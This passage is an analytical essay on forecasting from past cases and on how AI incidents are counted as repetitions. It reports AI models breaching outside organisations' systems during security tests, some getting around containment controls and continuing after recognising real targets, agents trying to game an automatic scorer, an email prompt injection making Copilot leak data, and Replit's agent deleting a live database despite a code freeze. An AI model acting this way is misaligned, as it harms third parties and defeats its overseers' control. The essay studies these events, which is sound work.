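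Servranckx, Vanhoucke and Aouam, in *Reference Class Forecasting to improve time and cost forecasts*, tested how many properties the projects in a class should share. They asked project managers which properties make projects similar, then formed classes from 52 real projects. Classes that shared one property improved time forecasts by 2.2 percentage points on average. The improvement was 6.9 points with five properties and 6.6 with six. Cost forecasts followed the same pattern. One would expect this if requiring more shared properties makes the cases more alike but eventually leaves too few of them. However, the results are preliminary, and the drop from five properties to six is small enough to be chance. Another way of calculating the correction, which allowed for how widely past errors varied, made forecasts worse than no correction, whatever the number of properties.

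Britain made reference class forecasting compulsory for major projects in 2003, while the United States did not adopt it widely. In *Curbing cost overruns in infrastructure investment*, Park (2021) examined 107 major projects and found that the average British overrun fell from 38 to 5 per cent after the change. British projects also stayed within budget more often than planners had aimed for, while American projects did so less often than planners had aimed for.

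The smaller British overruns do not mean that projects became cheaper, because larger budgets also reduce overruns. A project that costs £138 million overruns a £100 million budget by 38 per cent, but a £131 million budget by only 5 per cent. More accurate budgets are still useful, since a government that knows the likely cost may decide not to build. The change was not an experiment, so other things could have improved British estimates after 2003. Larger budgets could also encourage contractors to spend more. Planners who expect officials to add 60 per cent might lower their own estimates to compensate, and past overruns would then no longer be a guide to future ones.

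### Who chooses the class

Flyvbjerg and his colleagues blame overruns partly on *uniqueness bias*, in which planners ignore evidence from other projects because they think their own is different. In 2025 they reported that projects did worse when their managers saw them as more unusual.

That result has at least two explanations. Managers who think their project is unique may fail to learn from other projects, as Flyvbjerg argues. But some projects are unusual, and unusual projects may be harder to build. A survey can't easily separate these explanations, because the managers may be partly right about their projects. A better test would compare managers of equally unusual projects who had studied earlier projects with those who had not.

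The idea of uniqueness bias is still a useful warning, but people can misuse the term, as they do "outside view", to dismiss a difference that matters. For example, it would be wrong to call the farmer biased for pointing out that the new dam stood on limestone.

Critics have also noted that the method's advocates choose many of the classes. The consultancy Oxford Global Projects has a database that includes Flyvbjerg's own. It reviewed the evidence for the method for the British government, concluded that the method was still best practice, and supplied most of the data on foreign projects. It also examined 5,294 projects from Network Rail, which runs most of Britain's railways. It left them out of the class for new lines because most were maintenance or small improvements, with a median cost of £650,000. That seems sensible, and the report states the choice openly. But readers would need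 the records of individual projects, not just the published percentages, to find out how much the uplifts depend on such choices.

One way to choose a reference class is by how well it predicts. *Reference Class Selection in Similarity-Based Forecasting of Sales Growth* (2021) proposes this for forecasting companies' sales growth. The method groups each company with others that are similar on some measure and prefers the groups whose forecast range best matches what later happened. Planners could test forecasts of cost overruns in the same way. If budgets are set to have an 80 per cent chance of being enough, about one new project in five should exceed its budget. If half do, something is wrong with the class.

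Other critics, including Peter Love and his colleagues, think that complexity and honest error explain overruns better than bias does, and point out that estimators are sometimes too pessimistic. The uplift does not depend on which explanation is right, as long as the causes of past overruns persist. Knowing the cause matters more when those conditions change. If overruns come from poor ground surveys, for example, a government that starts paying for better ones should expect the old uplift to be too high.

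### Forecasting tournaments

Between 2011 and 2015, a US intelligence research agency ran tournaments in which thousands of people estimated the probability of political events, such as a leader losing office by a given date. Forecasters answered many questions and learned the results within months, so researchers could measure their accuracy much better than with eight conflicts.

Welton Chang and his colleagues reported in 2016 that a training course of less than an hour improved forecasters' Brier scores by 6 to 11 per cent compared with the scores of people who did not take it. A 10 per cent improvement would reduce a score of 0.20 to 0.18. The researchers assigned people to the course at random, so it very probably caused the improvement.

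The training taught forecasters to look for comparison classes, another name for reference classes. It also taught them other habits, such as updating their forecasts and reviewing their mistakes, so the experiment can't show how much of the improvement came from comparison classes. Forecasters who mentioned comparison classes in their explanations did tend to be more accurate. But they chose when to mention them, and may have done so mainly on questions with plenty of similar past cases, which could be easier to answer anyway.

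Christopher Karvetski and his colleagues found a similar pattern in 2022, when they used software to analyse the written reasons of forecasters in several tournaments. The best forecasters referred to comparison classes more often and weighed conflicting considerations more. Training also made people's reasons more like those of the best forecasters. These results are consistent with comparison classes improving accuracy, but careful people might both look up past cases and make better forecasts for other reasons. To isolate the effect, researchers could give a base rate to a randomly chosen half of the people answering each question.

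An experiment like this is easier with language models, because a researcher can change one instruction and leave everything else the same. In "Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities" (2025), Philipp Schoenegger and colleagues tried 38 prompts on four models. Most made almost no difference, but prompts that mentioned base rates helped slightly. Prompts that told the models to use Bayesian reasoning, a formal way of updating probabilities, made their forecasts clearly worse. All the models dated from 2024, so newer ones may respond differently. The experiment measured the effect of telling a model to consider base rates, and a model that does so can still choose the wrong class of past cases.

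### Where past cases help most

The best-supported successes come from building projects and tournament questions, which have clear outcomes. A final cost can be compared with an estimate, and a leader either leaves office by the date in the question or does not. Outcomes in the conflict study were less clear, so Green and Armstrong needed five people who knew what had happened to judge which listed outcome was closest.

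Both kinds of forecasting can draw on many past cases, but most of the experts in the conflict study recalled only one or two. The British report considers 20 to 30 similar projects enough for useful results. Structured analogies may still be worth using when no more cases can be found, but the evidence for them is much weaker than the evidence for uplifts.

The process that produces the outcomes must also be fairly stable. The rail projects in the British report date from 1964 to 2011, so a planner who uses them today assumes that cost estimates still go wrong in much the same way. She can check this by testing how well an uplift calculated from the older projects fits the newer ones. A forecaster with three past cases can't do the same, because splitting them would leave only one or two cases in each group.

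Quick feedback lets people notice when any of this has gone wrong. Tournament forecasters get it within months. A railway takes years to build, but a government with dozens of projects under way sees some finish every year. Forecasts of rare events are much harder to check. Suppose one forecaster gives a certain kind of accident a 5 per cent chance of happening each year and another gives it 10 per cent. Ten years without an accident have a probability of about 60 per cent if the first is right and 35 per cent if the second is. Someone who initially thought the two forecasts equally likely to be right would, after a decade without an accident, be only about 63 per cent confident in the first.

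## When one AI incident counts as a repeat of another

Counting how often AI systems cause a certain kind of accident requires a list of past accidents and a way to decide whether a new report describes a new accident or one already listed. Editors at the AI Incident Database, a public archive, have been making these decisions since it opened in November 2020, and their rules amount to a working definition of repetition.

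### Incidents, issues and variants

The current rules come from Atherton and McGregor (2026), in *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database*. They define three terms:

- An *AI incident* is an alleged harm or near harm to people, property or the environment in which an AI system is implicated.
- An *AI issue* is an alleged harm or near harm by an AI system that has not yet happened, or that nobody has detected yet.
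- An *AI incident variant* is a distinct incident that involves the same system as a known incident and has substantially similar causes and harms.

A system is implicated in a harm if the harm probably would not have happened in much the same way without it. A near harm is a harm that something outside the system prevents. The editors record an incident if a robot moves dangerously until a worker cuts the power, but usually not if the robot detects the problem and shuts itself down.

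The editors also distinguish incidents from reports. If a local newspaper describes a robotaxi blocking an ambulance and a regulator later announces an investigation into it, the database has two reports of one incident.

Variants were a response to a shortage of editors' time. By 2022 the database held more than 300 incidents and 2,000 reports. *Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants* (McGregor, Paeth and Lam, 2022) discussed at least nine reports that Israeli security forces were using facial recognition on Palestinians at checkpoints. None included a known misidentification, so the editors had no incident to record and could instead file the reports under a new category, "issue". But if every misidentification became public, one system could produce hundreds of nearly identical incidents. The paper proposed recording the first as an incident and numbering the others under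 it as variants. In a blog post that December, McGregor and colleagues added that large collections of variants could help developers test whether a system still made the same mistake.

In 2022, a variant had to have "the same causative factors" as the known incident. Taken literally, this excludes almost everything, since two misidentifications will differ in the face, the light or the camera angle. Under the present wording, the causes need only be substantially similar. This is more realistic but leaves editors to decide what counts as substantial.

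Comparing new events with the original incident but not with its variants can also make the count depend on which event came first. Suppose that a delivery robot hits one cyclist in thick fog, another in light mist at dusk, and a third on a clear night. An editor might find the dusk collision substantially similar to each of the others, but not find the fog and night collisions substantially similar to each other. If the fog collision came first, the dusk collision is a variant of it and the night collision is a new incident, which makes two incidents. If the dusk collision came first, both of the others are variants of it, which makes one.

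Other rules help people find cases but complicate counting. Editors may record a repeated event as a new incident if calling it a variant would hide a difference in place, actor or official response. They may also record a disinformation campaign and one fake video from it as separate incidents, so a researcher who adds up incidents could count the video twice. Atherton and McGregor also warn that a system named in 2022 may not be technically the same as one with that name in 2026, because products change.

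### Hazards and hard cases

In 2024 the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, published definitions for governments to share. It defines an *AI incident* as an event or series of events in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads to harm, such as injury, damage to property or a violation of rights. An *AI hazard* is an event or series of events that could plausibly lead to such harm.

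The AI Incident Database and the OECD classify near misses differently. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024) mentions Uber's self-driving cars running red lights, which the database records as an incident because someone could easily have been hurt. Under the OECD's definitions, running a red light without causing harm fits "hazard" better. Incident totals from two sources may therefore count different things. Paeth and colleagues planned to align the database's "issues" with the OECD's "hazards", but the October 2026 guide still uses "issue".

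They also describe four kinds of case that editors find hard to classify:

- Some harms have no clear beginning or end. Dutch authorities wrongly accused families of benefit fraud, partly because of a discriminatory algorithm, and some of the children went into foster care. Editors could record one incident or one for every family.
- One system may fail many times in much the same way. A US investigation of Tesla's Autopilot covered more than a dozen fatal accidents, and reports of such accidents often lack the details needed to tell one failure from another.
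- Some harms fall on society more than on any identifiable person. YouTube allegedly recommended more videos about election fraud to people who already doubted the result.
- Important facts may be missing, and developers may not have them either. Whether a harm would have happened without the AI system is a question about events that never took place.

The missing facts make variants especially hard to identify, because nobody can say that two events had similar causes if the cause of one is unknown. Some researchers who add their own classifications to the database mark each cause as known or potential. Others found that clearer definitions and examples made people's classifications more consistent, though some disagreement remained.

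### The Agent Incident Registry

An AI *agent* uses tools, such as a web browser or an email account, to act instead of only answering questions. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) describes a catalogue of 487 agent-related events that became public between 2022 and 5 September 2026. The researchers work for Anaconda, which sells security products for agents, and they declare this as a conflict of interest.

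They count records rather than articles, victims or files, under these rules:

- Several reports of the same event make one record.
- A campaign makes one record, however many malicious files or victims it involves.
- A security weakness and a later attack that uses it get separate records only if the attack has its own source and raises its own question about whether anyone was harmed.

The researchers searched 17 kinds of source and found 602 candidates. To find duplicates, they looked for shared identifiers, sources, quotations, dates and titles, and one curator reviewed every possible match. Merging 115 duplicates left 487 records. Otherwise, events that more people wrote about would have carried more weight. A second person later checked every record but could see the first person's labels, so the researchers report no measure of agreement such as kappa.

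Each record also includes whether a real party suffered harm. In July 2025, a coding agent on the Replit platform reportedly deleted a company's live database, which counts as *realised* harm. A month earlier, researchers showed that an email could make Microsoft's Copilot assistant leak data. That counts only as *demonstrated*, because nobody documented harm to a customer.

The main analysis covers 336 records in which a generative AI system, the kind that produces text or images, itself took the action. Adding up the registry's detailed figures gives this breakdown:

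| How the event became public | Records | Realised harm |
|---|---|---|
| attack or attempt seen in real use | 56 | 44 |
| failure without an attacker | 38 | 34 |
| weakness disclosed responsibly | 164 | 2 |
| research demonstration | 78 | 1 |
| total | 336 | 81 |

Realised harm occurred in 81 of the 336, or 24 per cent. But the share is 83 per cent in the first two rows combined and about 1 per cent in the next two. If researchers had published twice as many weaknesses and demonstrations, with the same share of harm, the overall figure would have been 84 of 578, or 15 per cent, even though agents would have been no safer.

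The share also depends heavily on a few publishers. The largest source, an independent research site, supplied 75 of the 336 records, none with realised harm. Leaving it out raises the share to 31 per cent, and leaving out the ten largest sources raises it to 40 per cent (67 of 166). Kumar and colleagues do not present 40 per cent as a better estimate, because the remaining sources are not a random sample either.

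Autonomy may make AI agents more dangerous, but these records can't show by how much. Realised harm appears in 54 per cent of records for fully autonomous agents and 8 per cent of those for assistants, but the two groups contain different mixes of incidents. Attacks or failures in real use account for 33 of the 59 records for fully autonomous agents, compared with only 7 of the 83 for assistants. When the researchers gave each group in the full catalogue the same mix of attacks, failures, disclosures and demonstrations, the shares involving realised harm became 45 and 42 per cent.

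Kumar and colleagues do not infer failure rates from any of these figures. The denominator would be the number of times that agents ran, which nobody has counted. Suppose that product A has 30 known failures in 10 million runs and product B has 3 in 100,000. B fails ten times as often, even though A has ten times as many failures. Even a good count of runs would not be enough, because companies may never notice or disclose some failures.

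Statisticians can sometimes estimate how many events are missing by comparing two lists. If one list has 40 events, another has 30, and 12 are on both, the estimated total is 40 × 30 / 12 = 100. This assumes that being on one list does not make an event more likely to be on the other. If journalists take stories from each other, the overlap might be 24 instead of 12, and the estimate would fall to 50. Kumar and colleagues therefore do not use their duplicates to estimate how many events are missing.

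The registry is more useful for finding gaps in safety tests, which doesn't require a denominator. All 1,054 of InjecAgent's test cases for agents include an attacker. The full registry has 92 failures with no attacker, 87 of which caused actual harm. Even a few such cases would show that InjecAgent misses a kind of failure that happens in practice.

### The security tests of 2026

In 2026 four developers disclosed that their models had entered real organisations' systems without permission while the developers or their partners were testing the models' hacking ability:

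- OpenAI announced on 21 July that its models were responsible for an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), they had got around controls meant to keep them off the internet. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by an organisation that evaluates AI models, found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated and about 700 had joined the attack.
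- Anthropic followed on 30 July. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes six test runs in which its Claude models entered the systems of three organisations. The tests involved an outside company, Irregular, and a mistake had left the internet accessible. Anthropic had told the models that it was not.
- Meta disclosed on 5 August that one of its models had entered another company's systems. The Star's *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026) reports that Meta attributed this to a misconfiguration by Irregular, which said it was the same problem that Anthropic had disclosed.
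- Google confirmed in late September that its Gemini model had entered three companies' systems in May, during a test run by Irregular, according to a report quoted by Willison (2026).

This count treats each outside organisation whose systems were entered as one event. The OpenAI agents' activity also counts as one event, as a single campaign, even though they also entered an application on another company's platform. That gives eight events. The count excludes incidents involving Irregular and the UK's AI Security Institute because, as Dubach notes in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, OpenAI later described them as separate from the Hugging Face attack.

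If several of the eight events share a property, every one after the earliest is a repetition in that respect:

| Shared property | Events | Repetitions |
|---|---|---|
| System: same model | none established | 0 |
| System: same product family | three Claude, three Gemini | 4 |
| Cause: a mistake left the internet accessible in a test with Irregular | three Anthropic, one Meta | 3 |
| Cause: the model continued after recognising a real target | one OpenAI, one Anthropic | 1 |
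| Cause: the test failed to keep the model away from outside systems | all eight | 7 |
| Harm: unauthorised entry to an outside organisation's systems | all eight | 7 |

The number of repetitions therefore ranges from none to seven. If all three of Google's cases involved the same Gemini model, the count in the first row would rise to two, and if the same mistake caused all three, the count in the third row would rise to six.

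Anthropic's three incidents each involved a different model. But one of them consisted of four runs in which the same model entered the same company's systems. Anthropic counts these as one incident because it groups runs by the organisation affected. Counting each run separately would add three repetitions, even if a repetition must involve the same model. If each participating agent counted as an event, OpenAI's attack would be about 700 events and Anthropic's three incidents would be six.

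The same mistake might also have affected every test that used Irregular's faulty set-up. If so, the four breaches in the third row had one continuing cause, so they are weak evidence about how often evaluation companies make such mistakes.

Anthropic calls its incidents "quite different" from OpenAI's. OpenAI's models broke through a barrier, while Anthropic's used a connection that was already open. Anthropic also stresses that it found the incidents itself and that its newest model stopped after realising the target was real, and it considers the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the model's values. These differences are real, but none of them concerns the harm to the organisations, and they don't all apply to every incident. Anthropic's oldest model recognised that it was attacking a real company and continued, as some of OpenAI's agents did.

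Observers may also disagree about the harm. Two records written by the OECD's automated monitor of AI incidents and hazards, both dated 6 August, almost certainly describe the same Meta breach. *Meta AI Model Exploits Security Flaw and Invades External Systems During Testing* (2026) treats the changes to the other company's systems as harm to property. *Meta AI Model Causes Security Breach During Testing* (2026) says that no damage occurred. Someone who included both records would count the breach twice and would also have to decide which description was right.

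The order in which developers disclosed the events can give the wrong idea of which ones were repetitions. OpenAI's announcement came first, but Anthropic's earliest incidents happened in April and Google's in May. The Hugging Face attack in July therefore repeated those breaches, although OpenAI could not have learned from them because nobody had disclosed them yet. (OpenAI traces its models' unauthorised internet access to late May, so Google's cases might not be earlier if the incident began then.)

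This also makes it hard to say when the events became a pattern. After Anthropic's disclosure, the law firm Lowenstein Sandler wrote that two disclosures "do not establish an industry pattern". A week after Anthropic's announcement, when Meta had also disclosed its case, Paganini wrote that it was no longer a one-off (*Meta AI Model Hacked a Company During Testing*, 2026). Paganini had the third disclosure as further evidence, but both comments count developers. There were already four events before Meta's disclosure if we count organisations, and Meta's case may have added nothing new if we count kinds of cause.

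### Which repetitions matter to whom

A regulator has good reason to start with the kind of harm. An organisation needs to know that someone has entered its systems, whether the cause was an open connection or a model that broke through a barrier. A reporting rule based on harm can also take effect before anyone knows the cause, and developers can less easily avoid reporting by calling their own case different. The Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) published a letter with questions about Meta's own safeguards and oversight, even though Meta had attributed the breach to Irregular's mistake. But a regulator who then required every developer to check for open connections would have addressed Anthropic's incidents much better than OpenAI's.

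Engineers need to group events by cause to learn which fix would have prevented them. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) presents root-cause analysis as a reason to collect incident reports. Checking every connection before a test might have prevented the breaches at Anthropic and Meta. OpenAI says it also needs better isolation and monitoring, and training that teaches models to stop when a task is impossible. Its agents had often kept working on tasks that none of its models had solved.

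Even careful investigators may describe the cause of the same incident differently. OpenAI says a main cause of the attack was agents trying to cheat by looking up solutions online. METR thinks the agents were mainly trying to learn how the automatic scorer worked, rather than to steal answers. The two accounts overlap, because OpenAI also reports that agents were reasoning about the scorer, but they could lead engineers to look for different earlier cases. The Decoder reports that METR has called for independent investigators to examine such questions, including whether particular training runs reinforced the behaviour.

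A forecaster needs events that share the system and the conditions that affect the outcome, and a count of the times nothing went wrong. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs in which a model could have reached the internet, a rare case where the total number of runs is known. Six breaches in that many runs is about one in 23,500. But this figure combines different models and tests, and only some of the runs may have used the faulty set-up. If 1,000 did, the rate among those was 0.6 per cent, or about one in 170. The six breaches were also not independent, since four involved the same company.

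The rate from security tests also can't be used directly to forecast breaches by ordinary ChatGPT users' agents, even if the model is the same, because the developers ran these tests with fewer safeguards than their public products have. In later experiments, OpenAI found that using the set-up and instructions from its public ChatGPT product could make a model more than 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure.

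A further 10,000 runs without a breach would not show that the repairs worked. Even at Anthropic's old breach rate, 10,000 independent runs would have about a 65 per cent chance of producing no breaches. The chance would be higher if breaches tend to occur in clusters, as these did.

Forecasting disclosures is different from forecasting breaches. Three developers disclosed breaches in about two weeks in July and August, but Anthropic found its cases because OpenAI's announcement had prompted it to search old records. Extending that pace into the autumn would have meant predicting how often companies look for and report past breaches, not how often new ones happen.

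## What past technology failures can tell about future AI incidents

*Artificial Intelligence Safety and Cybersecurity* (Yampolskiy and Spellchecker, 2016) listed 16 failures of AI systems from 1959 to 2016 and predicted that later failures would be more frequent and more serious. Roman Yampolskiy is a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, and his co-author, "M. S. Spellchecker" of Microsoft, is presumably fictitious. Yampolskiy's 2018 journal article, *Predicting future AI failures from historic examples*, made the same forecast.

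The list covers only failures of the intelligence a system was designed to have, and only the first failure of each kind. It leaves out hacking and other deliberate causes. Ten of the 16 entries date from 2015 or 2016, and Yampolskiy and Spellchecker call the trend exponential.

Some of that trend depends on what the list counts. A robot killed Kenji Urada in a Japanese factory in 1981, but the list omits his death because the authors did not blame such early accidents on machine intelligence. It does include a factory worker's death caused by a robot in 2015. If Urada's death counted, it would replace the 2015 death as the first of its kind, moving that entry to 1981. Recent failures were probably also easier to find. The list has nothing between 1983 and 2010, although people were already complaining about spam filters and automatic translation.

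The only property all 16 cases share is that an AI system failed at something it was meant to do. The paper draws a general rule from this: "An AI designed to do X will eventually fail to do X." It predicts, for example, that joke-writing software will sometimes be unfunny and that AI doctors will misdiagnose some patients in ways a human doctor would not. These predictions are very likely true. But like Hempel's law that people migrate to better living conditions, the rule is hard to refute, because a system that has not failed yet may still fail eventually.

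Later records fit the forecast of more frequent failures. *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (Williams and Yampolskiy, 2021) counted 92 incidents in the AI Incident Database, where an incident from July 2025 is numbered 1152. But the records would also have grown if each system had become safer while many more people used AI, or if editors had found more old cases. Without a count of uses, we cannot tell these explanations apart from the records alone.

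Whether failures have become more serious depends on the measure. Judged by what could have happened, the worst entry on the 2016 list is probably a 1983 false warning of a nuclear attack. The entries for 2016 include a fatal car crash and a Go program's loss of a game. *Classification Schemas for Artificial Intelligence Failures* (2019), which Yampolskiy co-wrote, proposes sorting failures by their source, their consequences, how many people they affected and whether anyone intended harm, which would make it possible to compare similar failures. A forecast about one of those categories would be easier to check than a forecast about failures in general.

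*Supervision policies can shape long-term risk management in general-purpose AI models* (2025) makes a more specific forecast. It uses the OECD monitor's counts for January 2018 to October 2024 to project incidents through 2030, when those involving robustness and digital security might exceed 1,000 a month. This forecast can be tested because it gives a number, a date and a source. But it could turn out right or wrong for reasons unrelated to AI safety, such as a change in how the OECD monitor collects news.

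### Accident theories from other industries

Williams and Yampolskiy looked for the conditions that make accidents likely instead of extrapolating from a count of past failures. They started with sociologist Charles Perrow's argument in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that some systems are bound to have accidents that their operators cannot understand at the time. These systems, such as nuclear power stations, have many parts that interact in unexpected ways, and they are *tightly coupled*, so trouble in one part quickly affects others. An AI component can make a system more prone to such accidents if operators do not understand what it does.

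High reliability theory is based on organisations that run dangerous systems for long periods without major accidents. They train constantly, keep backups, and let people on the spot make decisions while everyone shares the same safety goals. A third theory explains how such organisations become less safe. A good record makes people complacent, so they gradually depart from written procedures and are no longer prepared when an emergency comes.

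These properties are a more promising basis for forecasts than "an AI system failed", but forecasting from them is still difficult. An accident that is inevitable within a thousand years may not happen in the twenty years a company uses a system. Defenders of high reliability theory can also explain away any accident by saying the organisation had stopped being highly reliable, much as Polybius excluded Athens and Thebes from his cycle. To avoid this, an inspector would have to rate organisations before anything went wrong, perhaps by counting missed safety drills.

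One of Williams and Yampolskiy's examples is much more precise. In the 1970s and 1980s, engineers used controllers that adjusted their own settings as they ran. Such a controller could work well for a long time and then suddenly begin to swing back and forth. While everything was stable, its inputs varied too little for it to estimate the right settings, so the settings drifted. The swings then varied the inputs enough for the controller to correct itself. The long quiet period helped cause the failure, so it was poor evidence that these controllers were safe.

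The same could happen to an AI system that keeps learning from monotonous inputs. But the analogy doesn't apply to a language model whose developer stops training it before release, because the model doesn't drift while people use it. The analogy depends on whether the system adjusts itself during use, which an engineer can usually find out in advance.

Williams and Yampolskiy found malicious intent in only 8 of their 92 incidents, and concluded that under 10 per cent of AI incidents are malicious if those cases are representative. The cases may not be representative. Kumar and colleagues' registry of agents records 110 attacks or attempted attacks in real use and 92 failures without an attacker, so attacks make up 54 per cent of the two groups combined. The two collections cover different years and different kinds of system.

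### Whether AI is a normal technology

Some people forecast from the history of whole technologies instead of individual accidents. In "AI as Normal Technology" (2025), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compare AI to electricity and the internet. They expect AI to transform the economy, but over decades. Factory owners gained little from electric motors until they redesigned their buildings and the way people worked. Narayanan and Kapoor think AI will face similar delays, especially where mistakes are dangerous and regulators are cautious.

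The comparison between AI and past technologies depends on whether AI, like electricity, spreads only as fast as people and organisations can change. If it does, people should have time to notice early accidents and make rules, as they did with cars and aircraft.

Critics think that AI may lack this property. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, replied later that year in "AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology" that people were already adopting AI quickly and that AI systems able to do AI research could speed up their own development. For these critics, the decisive property is that AI can take over work that used to limit the pace of change. For example, a sufficiently capable AI system might redesign the factory it is used in, which an electric motor could not do.

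In *AI Risk Skepticism*, Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy (2023) argue that reassurance from history "stands on shaky ground". They discuss the argument that worrying about dangerous AI is like worrying about overpopulation on Mars. They quote the reply that people are already spending heavily on more capable AI, so a better comparison would be moving humanity to Mars without planning what to breathe. The point about spending is fair, but neither comparison helps anyone estimate how likely a disaster is.

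Yampolskiy uses past failures to predict more failures, but he does not draw comfort from the past. He argues that a superintelligent system, one far more capable than people, might fail only once because nobody could recover. If so, even many recoverable failures provide little reassurance, though they also provide little evidence that an unrecoverable one will happen, since the cases differ in the chance of recovery.

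Much of the disagreement is therefore about whether AI will fail in smaller ways first and whether people will learn from those failures. Both sides can cite the security breaches of 2026. Some agents got around controls meant to contain them, a kind of failure that electric motors have never had, but developers discovered the breaches, disclosed them and announced changes.

The two sides could test part of this disagreement by recording how long it takes for another developer to suffer a failure whose cause is already public. Narayanan and Kapoor's comparison would look stronger than the critics' if such failures became rarer as disclosures accumulated, and weaker if they stayed equally common. The test would be less informative about a sudden jump in capability, which might happen before anyone had time to learn.

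### Ranking past incidents for a new product

*RiskLens* (Tang, Zhang and Huang, 2026) describes a system that chooses past incidents for someone assessing a new AI product. The system draws on 2,034 incidents from a public archive and 10,443 products. In the original version, the language model GPT-4o assigned each product and each incident one value for each of eight properties. For example, an email tool might be a "web app" for "professionals".

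RiskLens gives each incident a score between 0 and 1:

score = σ(weights of the matching properties + 0.503 × text similarity + *b*)

Here *b* is a constant and σ(*x*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*x*)). The second column of the table gives the weights in the original version, and the third gives them after the researchers added 13 more properties.

| Matching property | Weight with 8 properties | Weight with 21 properties |
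|---|---|---|
| technology type | 1.178 | 0.791 |
| application domain | 1.058 | 0.823 |
| scale of operation | 0.940 | 0.774 |
| deployment setting | 0.859 | 0.839 |
| output type | 0.762 | 0.405 |
| target users | 0.650 | 0.469 |
| model class | 0.632 | 0.220 |
| interaction mode | 0.489 | 0.369 |

Suppose an incident would score 0.20 without a match in technology type or interaction mode. In the original version, a match in technology type would raise the score to 0.45, but a match in interaction mode only to 0.29. Readers who think interaction mode matters more can see which weights to dispute.

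GPT-4o rated 50,000 pairs of products and incidents from 1 to 5 on six questions about relevance and usefulness, and the researchers fitted the weights to its average ratings, not to data on which products later failed. Technology type has a large weight because it helps predict what GPT-4o considers relevant.

The researchers then compared RiskLens with a system that looks for similar text. For 50 products, they paired up the two systems' top five incidents and again used GPT-4o to judge which incident in each pair was more relevant. GPT-4o chose the RiskLens incident in 212 of 246 pairs, or 86.2 per cent, though this may partly reflect that RiskLens had learned to match GPT-4o's judgements. In a sample of 50 pairs, GPT-4o agreed with one of the researchers 86 per cent of the time. That is reassuring, but a person who finds an incident relevant can also be wrong about whether it will recur.

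The researchers asked 21 people with AI experience to try the system and learned some of what the first eight properties had missed. One participant pointed out that an incident about data use without consent might not apply to a company that already obtained informed consent. The 13 added properties include existing safeguards, the kind of harm, vulnerable groups and the country's laws. With all 21 properties, RiskLens won 91.4 per cent of its comparisons, up from 86.2 per cent. But the researchers had also changed the judging criteria to reflect what participants said, so the increase does not show that the new properties improved the rankings.

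Adding properties also changed the order of the old ones, with technology type falling from first place to third. "Safeguards present" ranked 14th of the 21, which seems low, since a safeguard can decide whether a failure does any harm. Tang and colleagues acknowledge that recording a safeguard does not show whether it would stop a particular failure. The scoring rule also adds points when the product and the incident have the same value for a property, so it cannot represent what may be the most important fact, that the product has a safeguard the failed system lacked.

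The researchers could test whether failures recur by checking whether products that scored high for a certain kind of incident were later involved in one more often than products that scored low. They have 9,688 products collected by October 2024 and 1,688 incidents added to their records since then. Most of the products are probably too obscure to appear in an incident archive, so the test might need a much larger sample or reports from the companies themselves. RiskLens won 128 of 150 comparisons in the researchers' own test on newer products, but that test again used GPT-4o to judge relevance.

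### Analogies in safety cases

Builders of aircraft and nuclear plants often have to write a *safety case*, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) proposes safety case templates for AI developers. It lists analogy as one of five ways to connect evidence to a claim, alongside deduction, induction, statistics and abduction (inferring the best explanation).

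An engineer might argue that a new pump is safe because an identical one ran safely for years under the same conditions. This argument works well if design and conditions largely determine how a pump behaves, which is close to a determination rule. According to Lee and colleagues, traditional safety cases depend on such predictability. But developers of large AI models often discover what a model can do only after training, and its behaviour can change with the wording of a request.

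The owner of an AI system may not know that it has changed. Suppose that in March a hospital tests an assistant that sorts patients, and in June the supplier replaces the underlying model but keeps the assistant's name, interface and instructions. The March version is now only a source case for the June version, and the hospital needs some reason to think that the update did not affect the results it cares about. It could repeat the March tests, but these might miss a new kind of error.

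Another common argument is that an AI system is no worse than whatever it replaces. This comparison is useful when nobody agrees on the right answers, but Lee and colleagues point out that the older system may never have been certified. If staff overlook 10 per cent of urgent cases and an AI assistant overlooks 9 per cent, the assistant passes even though both rates may be unacceptable. Whoever writes a safety case must at least record the comparison and the reason for relying on it, so a regulator can question both.

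### The Therac-25 and the Replit agent

The Therac-25 was a computer-controlled machine that treated cancer with electrons or X-rays. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) describes six massive overdoses between June 1985 and January 1987, which caused deaths and serious injuries. The manufacturer, Atomic Energy of Canada Limited, had built separate protective circuits and mechanical interlocks into its earlier Therac-20, which prevented unsafe operation whatever the software did. It left some of this hardware out of the Therac-25 and relied more on software.

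AECL was far too confident in the software. Its safety analysis of March 1983 put the probability that the computer would select the wrong energy at one in 100 billion, without justifying the figure. AECL apparently ignored programming errors in the analysis because it assumed that testing had dealt with them. A manager later told users that AECL had tested the software for 2,700 hours, then explained that he meant 2,700 hours of use. Even 2,700 hours without a failure would only have shown, with 95 per cent confidence, that the failure rate was no higher than about one in 900 hours.

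In July 2025, Replit's coding agent deleted a live database belonging to Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a business community for software companies. Lemkin had declared a code freeze, which meant the agent should change nothing. SFist (2025) reports that he had also told it to show him all proposed changes before making them. Kumar and colleagues classify the agent as semi-autonomous because it was working on a task Lemkin had given it but ran several important commands without asking him to approve each one.

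An *independent safeguard* is a control that still works when the software giving the commands is wrong. A mechanical interlock or a database permission that an agent cannot change can be one. The code freeze was not one, because it worked only if the agent obeyed it. After the deletion, Replit began automatically separating customers' live databases from development databases, according to Fortune (2025).

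| Property | Therac-25 | Replit agent | Analogy |
|---|---|---|---|
| software controlled the harmful step | yes | yes | positive |
| no independent safeguard stopped it | yes | apparently yes | positive |
| users received false information afterwards | yes | yes | positive |
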